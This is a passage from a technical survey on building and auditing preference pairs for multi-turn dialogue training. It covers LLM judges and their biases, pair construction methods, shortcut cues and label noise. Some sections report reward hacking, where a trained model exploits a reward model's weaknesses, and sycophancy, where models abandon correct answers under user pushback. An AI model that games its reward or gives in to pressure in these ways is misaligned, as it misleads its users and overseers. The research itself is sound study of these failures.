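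Four measures rate each reply. The C score penalises contradictions of the persona, and the P score measures how close the reply is to it in meaning. UE and Coh-UniEval mainly rate how well the reply fits the conversation. The total is

$$S = \frac{C + P + UE + Coh}{4} + w_1 s_{\text{length}} + w_2 s_{\text{format}}$$

where $s_{\text{length}}$ and $s_{\text{format}}$ reward replies that keep to the requested length and file format. The length weight $w_1$ is twice the format weight $w_2$, because strict enforcement of the format had made the replies worse.

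Six replies to each record allow 15 pairs. The team kept those with a large enough gap in $S$, written $\Delta S$, which left about 9,000 pairs, or six per record. During training, each pair has a weight of $\sigma(\Delta S)$. A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.55 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88, so even very clear pairs count less than twice as much as marginal ones.

Afzoon and colleagues trained a small Qwen2 model on these pairs. For comparison, they trained the same model with ordinary DPO on pairs that differed only in whether the reply had a valid format. They tested on 1,000 new records:

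| Model | Coh-UniEval | C | UE | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.37 | −0.31 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | −0.23 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | −0.22 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Small Qwen2, format pairs | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Small Qwen2, PersoDPO | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

PersoDPO beats the three larger models on every measure and the format-only version on three of the four. On the fourth, Coh-UniEval, it scores 0.70 against the format-only version's 0.98, a large gap that the paper describes as "slightly lower". Averaging the four measures, as the labelling formula does, gives PersoDPO 0.41 and the format-only version 0.39, so the elaborate labels seem to have improved very little even on the average used to create them.

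The 0.98 is doubtful because the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.49, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1 with an average that high. The table also leaves out the small Qwen2 model before training, so we can't tell how much either kind of pair improved it. Most importantly, the paper uses the same measures to choose the winners and to score the test, and it reports no human evaluation. The results show that the model learned to score well on these measures, but people would have to read its replies to judge whether they suit the user better.

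### Kyutai: judging real spoken conversations

In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) applied a judge to people's conversations with Moshi, a voice assistant from the French lab Kyutai. Moshi can listen and speak at the same time, so besides saying something wrong, it can interrupt people or fail to answer them.

The team transcribed the conversations and discarded the users' audio for privacy. Mistral Large 2 then scored each of Moshi's replies from 0 to 4 on seven criteria: helpfulness, safety, accuracy, following instructions, tone, interrupting, and failing to respond. The prompt contained the dialogue and an instruction to judge each reply using only the turns before it. Because language models read timestamps unreliably, a program also checked for interruptions and long silences.

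A low-scoring reply became the rejected one. Mistral then used the context, the faulty reply and its own criticism of it to write a short, informal replacement, changing as little as possible. If Moshi had interrupted the user with an otherwise good answer, the chosen reply gave the same answer after the user had finished. A speech synthesiser then turned the text back into audio.

The procedure yielded 283,740 pairs, or 154,301 if each context appears only once. Of the smaller set, 57% concerned only timing, 20% only content, and 23% both. The overlapping contexts added little, and the final mixture had 93,490 pairs with fewer silences. The table shows average accuracy on spoken questions, average safety and the length of Moshi's replies in words:

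| Training pairs | Questions | Safety | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| Content faults only | 36.7 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Silences only | 39.4 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| Final mixture | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

Mistral's corrections to content hardly helped on their own and made the model less safe. Nearly all the improvement came from cases where an answer was missing, which a program can detect without a judge. Mistral still wrote the missing answers, so it was probably more useful for these pairs as a writer than as a judge.

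People then talked to both versions of Moshi, and annotators rated 99 transcripts of each. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained version was more coherent, engaging and helpful. In longer ones it was still more engaging, but the other results were mixed. Wu and colleagues point out that most of their pairs corrected the first faulty reply in a conversation, which would explain why the benefit faded.

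### Order, length and familiar writing

In *AMULET*, Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025) measured how much swapping the replies helps. They tested judges on existing preference pairs whose contexts had at least four user messages, and counted a judgement as right only if the judge picked the chosen reply in both orders. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o was right on 55.7% of a set of human-labelled pairs from Anthropic, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

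They then had GPT-4o start by describing what each message was doing, such as asking, thanking or complaining. In a further version, which they call a jury, they used two other GPT-4o prompts to settle the cases where the answer had changed with the order.

| GPT-4o on Anthropic's pairs | Right in both orders | Changed with the order | Wrong in both orders | Label noise in what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
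| One prompt | 59.8% | 15.9% | 24.3% | 29% |
| Three prompts | 64.1% | 5.0% | 30.9% | 33% |

The last column assumes that the builder discards pairs whose winner changed. The three prompts leave the builder with noisier labels because, although they get more pairs right, they also get more wrong. The same happens on the WildFeedback pairs, where noise rises from 13% to 15%. A builder who can easily generate more candidates is therefore better off dropping the undecided pairs than using a tie-break.

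Swapping the order of the two replies doesn't help with the 24.3% of cases where GPT-4o chose the same reply both times and disagreed with the label. Some of these disagreements may come from mistakes by the original annotators, since Ramnath and colleagues found many pairs in which both replies were equally plausible.

Swapping the order of the answers also doesn't remove the judge's preference for longer ones, so a test such as AlpacaEval 2 has to correct its win rates for length. But longer replies after training don't always come from a biased judge. When Kyutai trained on its final mixture with plain DPO instead of a length-normalised version, replies averaged only 24.1 words, and question accuracy was 36.2, almost the same as before training.

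Judges may also favour their own style. GPT-4o scored 19 percentage points higher on WildFeedback than on Anthropic's pairs, and it had written the chosen replies in WildFeedback's main version. Three specialised reward models also scored 9 to 15 points higher on WildFeedback, so most of GPT-4o's difference is probably due to WildFeedback's pairs being easier. Self-preference may account for some of the rest.

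*RankJudge* gives clearer evidence of a related effect. GPT-5.5 wrote the original test conversations and ranked second among the judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so neither judge was choosing its own writing over another model's. Models seem to find faults more easily in text they wrote themselves, though Tang and colleagues call the effect self-preference. Either explanation is a reason to use a judge from a different model family than the candidates.

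### Faults that span several turns

In each *RankJudge* pair, both conversations discuss the same document, and one contains a single flawed turn. The judge has to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The flaws include contradicting an earlier turn, forgetting an instruction and failing to ask a clarifying question. The flawed turn matches the others in length and tone, so the judge cannot use either to find it.

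The judges found invented answers and needless refusals easiest. Contradictions were less obvious, and at least one judge got the diagnosis wrong in nearly all of the 96 cases. Missing clarifying questions were the hardest. The team's ratings imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge, would fully diagnose a typical case 92% of the time, compared with 48% for Opus 4.7 and 1% for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Some of this difficulty comes from bad test items, because 11 of the 17 pairs that human checkers removed were of this type. Still, judges seem weakest at recognizing when a clarifying question is missing, which is what decides the original coffee-machine case.

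*SKG-Eval* (2026) compares a judge with a method that records the facts stated in each turn and checks new statements against them. The judge gave conversations by gpt-oss-20b an average score of 0.988, and the other method gave them 0.766. The paper concludes that judges reward fluent writing and penalise contradictions too lightly. That is plausible, but the difference between two automatic scores doesn't show which score a person would agree with.

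Reward models have similar trouble. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) tested several on multi-turn conversations and found that some performed at or below chance. In Ramnath and colleagues' tests, the strongest reward model matched 68.7% of Anthropic's labels. On a larger set of Anthropic conversations, its accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.1% for those with at least seven user messages, so length alone was not the main problem.

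Better instructions may not make up for a weaker judge. Tang and colleagues tried four improved prompts on Opus 4.7, including definitions of the flaws and step-by-step reasoning, but none made it as good as the older Opus 4.6. They recommend switching judges over rewriting prompts. Asking the judge a narrow question can also help. In *Locomo-Plus* (2026), a judge agreed closely with two human annotators when it only had to check whether a reply respected a particular fact or wish from earlier in the conversation. A builder could first have a model list the customer's standing requests, then check each candidate against the list.

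### What a panel of judges can fix

If judges made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would remove most of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The number of independent votes in a panel of $k$ judges is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391 in the main test, which gives 2.18 votes for nine judges. Even an endless supply of similar judges could not exceed about 2.6.

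The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best judge 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. In two other tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Even when the panel was unanimous, 9% of its verdicts were wrong. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

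These three tests were about the logical relation between short sentences, so the exact figures may not apply to dialogue. But Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes, 2.0, on a set of ordinary preference pairs.

A panel can still dilute one model's biases, such as a preference for its own phrasing. *CyclicJudge* (2026) does this with fewer judge calls by spreading several judges over the items instead of using all of them on each. For preference data, the same judge should score both replies in a pair, because two models may give the same reply different scores. Neither approach corrects a mistake that all the judges share, such as preferring a reply that confidently offers a refund when a clarifying question would be better.

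### When the trained model outgrows its judge

A judge doesn't have to write as well as the model it assesses. In *RankJudge*, Gemma 4 31B, an open model, was a better judge than Opus 4.7. Checking whether a reply promises an email is also easier than writing a helpful reply.

A judge's biases become a problem when they are larger than the remaining differences in quality between replies. Suppose a judge in effect adds half a point to the longer reply. Early in training, the better of two candidates may lead by two points, and the bonus doesn't change which one wins. Later, when the candidates differ by 0.3 points, the longer one wins even if it is worse. More pairs from the same judge then mostly teach the model to write longer replies.

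Training repeatedly against a fixed scorer makes this worse. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model talked to simulated patients while a reward model scored each of its replies. The trained model exploited the same weaknesses as in single-turn training, even though the reward model had access to the earlier turns and could have penalised habits such as starting every reply with "Okay".

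Correcting a weak judge's errors still takes many human-verified labels. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, even the best statistical correction saves at most half the labels that an equally accurate evaluation would need without the judge.

A better option is to give the judge information that the trained model didn't have. The shop's judge could read the courier's records and the customer's next message, neither of which the assistant had when it replied. A judge of code could read test results. Without such information, the builder needs a stronger judge or people with the relevant expertise, and should stop adding pairs once the judge's choices no longer agree with theirs.

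## Making the worse conversation on purpose

A builder who introduces a flaw into one conversation in a preference pair doesn't need a judge to find it. The flawed conversation can come from a weaker model or from an assistant given deliberately bad instructions. But the label is correct only if that conversation is actually worse than the other.

### Pairs from stronger and weaker models

The simplest way to make the worse conversation is to have a weaker model write it. Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, collected answers to 52,000 instructions from three OpenAI models and always marked the stronger model's answer as chosen, using a public leaderboard to rank the models. They trained LLaMA-7B with DPO on each pairing of models and compared the results with a copy trained only to imitate ChatGPT.

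| Chosen / rejected | Stronger model's win rate on the leaderboard | LLaMA's win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 / InstructGPT | 95.3% | 59.6% |
| ChatGPT / InstructGPT | 89.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 / ChatGPT | 83.5% | 56.0% |

If the leaderboard is accurate, about 5% of the labels are wrong in the first row and 16.5% in the third. Xu and colleagues suggest that low noise explains why the widest gap worked best. But the second row did worse than the third, even though it should have less noise, so the quality of the chosen answers seems to matter too. Training LLaMA just to imitate GPT-4 gave 61.2%, better than any of the three. DPO did better only when LLaMA had already learned to imitate ChatGPT, reaching 70.4% compared with 65.1% for further training on GPT-4's answers.

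Other methods from 2023 relied on prompts. Reinforcement learning from contrast distillation (RLCD) prompted one model to behave in two ways, for example more and less harmlessly. AutoPM had language models write pairs according to helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and added replies of widely varying quality.

The stronger model doesn't have to be very strong. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, a leading open model, across 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3 started from the same model, but its pairs came from much larger models, with GPT-4o judging them. Geng and colleagues found that the chosen answers only had to be roughly as good as the trained model's own. Beyond that, the size of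 the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers mattered most.

### MUSIC: a flaw in every turn

Li and colleagues wanted a reward model that could assess a whole conversation, so they needed pairs with flaws spread over several turns. Their method, MUSIC (multi-step instruction contrast), works as follows:

1. Take a conversation of at most five turns from an existing preference dataset and cut it after a random turn. The part before the cut is the shared context.
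2. Make two copies. In each one, a user simulator reads the conversation so far and writes the next message.
3. In the chosen copy, the assistant answers that message.
4. In the rejected copy, a hidden prompt tells the assistant to invent a related but different request and write a good answer to that instead.
5. Save each user message with the reply it received, delete the invented request, and go back to step 2. The simulation runs for up to five turns.

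Suppose the coffee-machine customer has received her replacement and the assistant has explained how to set it up. The builder cuts the conversation there and continues it for two turns:

| | Chosen copy | Rejected copy |
|---|---|---|
| She asks | How often to descale the machine | How often to descale the machine |
| Hidden request | None | How to descale the machine |
| The reply covers | Every two months | The steps for descaling |
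| She then asks | Which descaler to buy | Again, how often to do it |
| Hidden request | None | How often to clean the milk nozzle |
| The reply covers | A suitable product | After every use |

Everything in the rejected copy is accurate and clearly written, so a reader has to compare the replies with the user's questions to notice that the assistant never answers them.

Li and colleagues added 31,000 MUSIC pairs to about 73,000 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset. They trained one Gemma-2-9B reward model on the Skywork pairs alone and another on the mixture, then used each to steer conversations that began from 1,000 prompts. At each of three turns, an assistant wrote two, four or eight candidate replies, and the reward model picked one. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each pair of finished conversations in both orders and preferred those steered by the MUSIC-trained model. The advantage generally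 grew with the number of candidates.

Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote both the chosen and rejected sides of the MUSIC pairs and played the user in the test. Its ordinary replies were the chosen ones, so the reward model may have partly learned to prefer replies that sound like Gemini. Gemma wrote the test candidates, so Gemini can't simply have been favouring its own text, but a comparison by human judges would be more convincing.

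RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test with existing labels, avoids this circularity. Accuracy on it rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Nearly two thirds of the gain came from reasoning, which rose from 78.6% to 82.5%, while chat fell slightly, from 91.9% to 91.6%. Li and colleagues found the reasoning result surprising and suggest that coherent dialogues may teach a model to follow steps.

The experiment lacks a control model trained with 31,000 extra pairs that differ only in the last turn. Without it, the gain could come from more varied data rather than from flaws in several turns. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the baseline went through its pairs about 2.2 times and the MUSIC model about 1.5 times. That difference alone could have made the baseline overfit more.

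### RPO: changing the instruction

A builder can also leave both replies alone and change the instruction until one of them is clearly better. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, do this for conversations in which the assistant has several standing rules to follow. Suppose the shop has four rules and the assistant has written two replies:

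| Shop's rule | Reply E | Reply F | Rule when E is chosen | Rule when F is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the delivery day | Yes | Yes | Same | Same |
| Use at most 40 words | Yes | No | Same | Use more than 40 words |
| No exclamation marks | Yes | No | Same | Use an exclamation mark |
| End with a question | No | Yes | Don't end with a question | Same |

E follows three of the four original rules and F follows two, so E wins. But if E becomes the chosen reply, the pair also teaches the model to ignore the last rule, because E breaks it and F follows it. Reverse preference optimization (RPO) reverses that rule in the instruction, so E now follows all four rules and F follows only one. The builder can make a second pair by reversing the two rules that F breaks and marking F as chosen.

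The loss is the DPO loss with an added margin:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_w}{q_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{q_l}\right] - \gamma g\right)$$

Here $g$ is the number of rules on which the replies differ, and the probabilities are for the replies given the rewritten instruction. Huang and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.05$. In the example $g$ is three, so the margin is 0.15, and the model has to separate the replies a little further to reach the same loss.

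The team sampled five replies per turn from the model being trained and had GPT-4o-mini check them against each rule. When they built ordinary pairs from such samples, the chosen reply was at least as good on every rule only 63% of the time. They tested the trained models on SysBench, which has five-turn conversations with standing rules, and Multi-IF, which has three-turn conversations:

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | SysBench | Multi-IF |
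|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 66.6 |
| DPO | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| RPO without the margin | 65.5 | 68.1 |
| RPO | 67.1 | 69.2 |

RPO beats DPO by 4.6 points on SysBench and 2.5 on Multi-IF. Without the margin, roughly three fifths of each gain remains. The SysBench figure may be slightly too high, because $\gamma$ was set to 0.05, the best of six values tested on that same benchmark. With the other five, the lead was 2.5 to 3.6 points. RPO gets more pairs from the same replies, but this doesn't explain its advantage, since it led by 3.7 points when both methods had 5,000 pairs.

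The model doesn't always reverse a rule correctly. In a hand check of 500 reversals, 85.2% were perfect and another 4.0% acceptable, but 8.4% were bad and 2.4% of the rules had no usable opposite. For example, the model turned "end with an exclamation mark" into "end with a period", but a reply that ends with a question mark breaks both rules. If the chosen reply broke two rules, the chance that at least one reversal fails is about 20%.

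A builder should drop any pair that requires reversing a safety rule. One realistic rule in the paper requires a medical assistant to send a user with heart attack symptoms to a proper medical institution. If a reply breaks this rule, RPO would reverse the rule and mark the dangerous reply as chosen, which would teach the model to obey a bad instruction.

### Learning the marks of spoiling

Artificially worsened replies often differ from good ones in ways unrelated to quality. *DynaCF* (2026) describes how reward models learn shortcuts such as length, formatting and template phrases, which predict the training label but are not what the builder wanted to teach.

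In an extreme case, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of GPT-4 and InstructGPT responses, then trained a chat model against it. When asked for a vegan version of fried rice, the chat model produced gibberish, which the reward model scored at 34.6, compared with 22.2 for a coherent recipe. They attribute this to superficial differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT. A model trained with DPO on the same pairs did not collapse this way.

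DPO can still exaggerate a surface difference. In a deliberately simple experiment, Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer replies with three bold headings over replies with two. Its average rose from 5.9 headings per reply to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Training the model to imitate the three-heading replies instead lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how much a mark reveals when the same two models write every pair. Suppose the stronger model uses a mark, such as a bulleted list, in a share $p_c$ of its replies and the weaker model uses it in a share $p_r$. Someone who looks only for that mark can guess the label with accuracy

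$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left|p_c - p_r\right|$$

If the mark appears in 70% of the better conversations and 30% of the worse ones, guessing the label from the mark alone is 70% accurate, and collecting more pairs doesn't lower that. Overall accuracy can also understate the problem. If the stronger model uses more lists for technical questions and fewer, by the same amount, in small talk, lists may seem unrelated to the label across the dataset but still predict it within each topic.

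In the team's experiments, the original dataset, built with many models and a judge, raised OLMo2-1B's average score by 4.80 points. Pairs from two fixed models lowered it by 0.14 on average. Because the original data also used a judge, the difference can't be attributed to variety alone. However, for most of the models tested, using more generators without a judge recovered part of the loss. These results seem hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' success with a single pair of small models. The two teams trained different models on different prompts, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

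MUSIC's pairs may contain cues that give away the label too. The rejected replies come from a special prompt with a fixed output format, while the chosen ones come from an ordinary chat prompt. The simulated user may also start repeating herself or complaining on the rejected side, as in the descaling example. A reward model could learn to detect complaints, which wouldn't help it choose a reply before the user has reacted. RPO has less of this problem if the builder keeps both pairs, because each reply is chosen once and rejected once, so its style alone can't predict the label.

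One way to test for marks is to train a simple classifier on features that carry little meaning, such as length, punctuation and common function words, and measure how well it predicts the labels of new pairs. The classifier is run separately for each topic, and once on the user's messages alone. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a classifier based on function words scored between 0.61 and 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5. A high score is a warning but doesn't prove that the reward model uses the mark. The next step is to have one model paraphrase both sides in the same style and check whether the reward model still prefers the right one.

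Xin (2026) went further in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, training one model on original multiple-choice questions and another on a version with both right and wrong answers rewritten. The model trained on the original questions relied no more on the marks of model-written text than the other did. But the marks were faint, and after only 60 training steps the first model answered 28.3% of four-option questions correctly, barely better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence that stronger marks are harmless.

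### Flaws the model doesn't have

Every rejected reply in MUSIC has basically the same flaw: it answers a related question instead of the one asked. The shop's assistant may rarely do that. It might more often refund people without asking what they want, or forget in turn six that a customer asked for emails. A reward model trained on MUSIC pairs could then do well on new MUSIC pairs but miss most of the shop's actual problems.

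A builder can check whether the deliberate flaws match the model's real ones by collecting about 100 failed conversations from the model being trained. The builder sorts them by type of fault, has someone correct each faulty reply, and counts how often the reward model scores the correction higher. After DPO, the builder reruns the same opening situations and counts each type of fault. If forgotten requests are as common as before, the pairs contained the wrong flaws. The builder could then replace the general contrast prompt with specific ones, such as an instruction to ignore a request from an earlier turn, or use the model's own failures as rejected replies.

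### A rejected side that isn't worse

Spoiling a conversation sometimes fails to make it worse. If the customer writes only "What about cleaning?", the assistant may invent a more specific request that happens to be what she meant. Judging by the leaderboard figures, a weaker model also occasionally gives the better answer.

A reward model's accuracy is a poor way to detect wrong labels. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers randomly swapped labels in Anthropic's data. Swapping about a sixth of the labels halved the average gap between chosen and rejected scores for one reward model, and swapping a third halved it for another, but accuracy did not track the shrinking gap. The scores also depended more on length as the labels got worse. A better check is to have people compare a random sample of pairs without seeing the labels. If they prefer the side labeled "worse" in 20 of 200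 pairs, the share of wrong labels is probably between 6% and 15%.

Even this test can miss a fault that no single pair shows. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) examines Olmo 3 7B, whose developers took nearly half its preference pairs from Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then objected with messages such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it.

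Training only on the Qwen pairs gave 35%, and swapping their labels gave 0.6%. The larger Qwen model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, so the supposedly worse model was better in this respect. The problem was hard to see in the data because only 4% of the full dataset was multi-turn, and the chosen replies agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not fix it. Pairs that a judge had selected from many models did less than half as much damage. The multi-turn pairs that Graf and colleagues built for Olmo also set strong models against weak ones, so they could have the same fault.

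Before generating any pairs, a builder can give both models the same two-turn test and compare how often each gives in. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two rates explained about three quarters of the variation in how often the trained model gave in. If the stronger model gives in far more often than the weaker one, the builder should pair it with a different model or draw the chosen replies from several models.

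## Checking the pairs before training and the model afterwards

Every labelling signal mislabels some pairs, and a builder can find many of these errors before training. Programs can run the first few checks on the whole dataset, so people only have to read a sample of the remaining pairs.

### Duplicates and small score gaps

Near-duplicates are the easiest thing to remove. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, trained models to rewrite bleak explanations of bad events more hopefully, using DPO pairs picked by a model judge. They filtered out near-duplicates with a ROUGE-L score above 0.95, which measures how much of two texts consists of the same words in the same order. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, had GPT-2 finish Shakespeare's sonnets. They kept only endings whose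 overlap with the original, measured in short strings of characters, was between 60 and 90 out of 100, to remove both gibberish and near-copies.

A filter like this can also remove good pairs. Suppose two 30-word replies to the coffee-machine customer are identical except that one promises delivery on Friday and the other on Monday. They share 29 of their 30 words, so ROUGE-L is about 0.97 and the filter removes the pair, even though only one of the delivery dates is before the party. In a support dataset, it is safer to keep near-identical replies that differ in a date, a number or a "not".

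Repeated contexts are another problem, because if one complaint appears in 300 pairs, the model trains on it 300 times. The builder should put all the pairs from one conversation in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the test will contain contexts that the model saw in training.

The next filter removes pairs with nearly equal scores. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues had their judge rate each rewrite from 1 to 5 on four criteria and required the averages in a pair to differ by at least 0.5. The tutoring pairs described earlier needed a gap of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a similar threshold (a tenth of the range, compared with an eighth). To choose a threshold for a new judge, the builder can have it score the same 100 replies twice. If a typical score moves by 0.4 between runs, a gap of 0.5 is weak evidence that one reply is better. Most of RLHI's gain disappeared without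 filtering.

### Length and contradictory labels

The builder should then count how often the chosen side is longer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which some model judges still gave high scores to long medical answers paired with unrelated questions.

A high count of pairs won by the longer reply isn't necessarily a mistake, because good answers sometimes need more words. But if people prefer the longer reply in 55% of a random sample and it is labeled the winner in 70%, the labels are biased toward length. The builder can then drop some of the pairs in which the longer reply won until its share falls to 55%.

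Another check is whether the same type of reply is preferred in some pairs and rejected in similar ones. Suppose the dataset has 80 pairs in which a parcel is missing, the customer hasn't said what she wants, and one reply asks her while the other gives a refund. Asking is preferred in 44 pairs and refunding in 36. These labels nearly cancel out, so the model will learn little about when to ask. The labels may just be noisy, or the grouping may have missed something, such as whether the customer has a deadline. Splitting the 80 pairs by deadline would show whether that explains the difference.

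Pairs contradict each other only if they compare the same two types, in similar contexts, with opposite winners. Counting how often each type is chosen and rejected is not enough to find these contradictions, because a type can consistently lose to one type and beat another. In the example with FinVolution's method, reply B lost to A and beat C.

### A blind audit

People should now label a random sample of the remaining pairs without seeing the automatic labels, with the two replies in random order. Suppose they agree with the labels on 150 of 200 pairs. The 95% interval is

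$$0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} \approx 0.75 \pm 0.06$$

so the true rate of agreement is probably between 69% and 81%. Halving this margin takes four times as many pairs. The size of the whole dataset hardly matters, and 200 pairs are about as informative for a set of 200,000 as for a set of 5,000.

Some of this agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

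Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If each position wins about half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.5.

The same percentage agreement gives a higher kappa when there are more categories. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues checked 1,000 items from their dataset, each labelled with one of seven explanation styles, and experts agreed with 91.1% of the labels. That is a kappa of 0.89, but with two categories it would have been 0.82. Experts had also reviewed the doubtful cases, about 30% of the data, while the team was building the dataset, so the result is little evidence of how accurate purely automatic labels would be.

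Human labels contain errors too. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites an estimate that 19–37% of crowdworkers' preferences on one set of chat questions were wrong. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 25% noise in Anthropic's human-labelled data.

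Suppose the auditors are right 90% of the time and their errors are independent of the labels' errors. If a share $p$ of the labels is correct, agreement is $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$. Setting this to 0.75 gives a $p$ of about 0.81, so label noise is about 19% rather than 25%. If the auditors and labels share errors, for example through a common bias toward long replies, the audit will overestimate the labels' accuracy.

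If two people judge each pair, the builder can compare the 75% with how often they agree with each other. Two auditors who are each right 90% of the time would agree on only 82% of pairs, so the 75% is better than it looks. Auditors should also be able to answer "no clear difference".

The 50 disagreements are worth examining more closely than the percentage. For example, the automatic labels might have chosen the longer reply in 35 of them, even though the auditors preferred the longer reply in about half of the whole sample. If the errors were unrelated to length, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so this labelling signal would probably be biased toward longer replies.

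### Why the kind of error matters

Suppose people would prefer reply B to reply A 90% of the time, and a random quarter of the labels are the wrong way round. B then wins in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, of the labels. *ROPO* (2024) gives the general rule for the preference that DPO ideally learns when a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random:

$$P_{\text{noisy}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\epsilon)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

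With $\epsilon$ at 0.25, the factor is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the average training signal is half as strong but still points in the right direction. More data helps because random errors increasingly cancel out while the signal adds up. As a rule of thumb, the builder needs $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to compensate, which is four times as many at 25% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

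Adding more pairs doesn't correct systematic errors. If the mislabeled quarter of the dataset consists of all the pairs in which a clarifying question should have won, the model learns not to ask one, and doubling the dataset doubles the number of mislabeled pairs along with the correct ones.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that randomly swapping the order of the two replies makes errors skewed towards one position equivalent to evenly spread errors. Swapping does not help with a bias towards length, because the longer reply is longer in either position.

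### Experiments with flipped labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler measured how much random label errors hurt training. They trained a small model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in Anthropic's dialogues. A larger reward model supplied the "true" labels, which they then corrupted to a chosen noise level. Below 30% noise, ten extra percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, training still improved the model slightly.

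The team tried three kinds of noise, found little difference between them, and concluded that the rate of noise matters more than the type. But all three kinds were unsystematic. None imitated a judge that always prefers longer replies or a customer who objects only to bad news, so the result doesn't show that biased labels are harmless.

DPO also tolerated moderate random noise fairly well in other tests. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a DPO model's win rate on a planning task was 83.0% with 10% of labels flipped and 79.6% with 30%, compared with 47.7% before DPO. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), accuracy at telling chosen from rejected replies fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40%.

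Im and Li's theory may explain why results vary. It predicts that error stays near zero even as random noise increases, provided that good and bad replies are clearly different and there are enough pairs. Pairs of similar replies require far more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that its predicted scaling trend still held when 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, though the data fit it slightly less closely. The paper suggests that more samples are needed before the noise averages out.

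A builder who knows the noise rate can also correct the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(\text{label as given}) - \epsilon\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\epsilon}$$

In the earlier example with the refund and the question, the DPO loss was 0.31 with the right label and 1.31 with the wrong one. At 25% noise, the corrected losses are −0.19 and 1.81. With three correct labels for every wrong one, the corrected losses average 0.31, the same as with no noise. At 50% noise, the correction's denominator is zero because the labels contain no information.

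*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) found that this loss performed better than ordinary DPO when noise was high. The loss assumes that labels are flipped at random, and the builder has to supply the flip rate $\epsilon$, which the audit can also estimate. The *Guide* suggests that 5–20% covers most real datasets, which looks optimistic next to the 20–40% that Gao, Alon and Metzler give.

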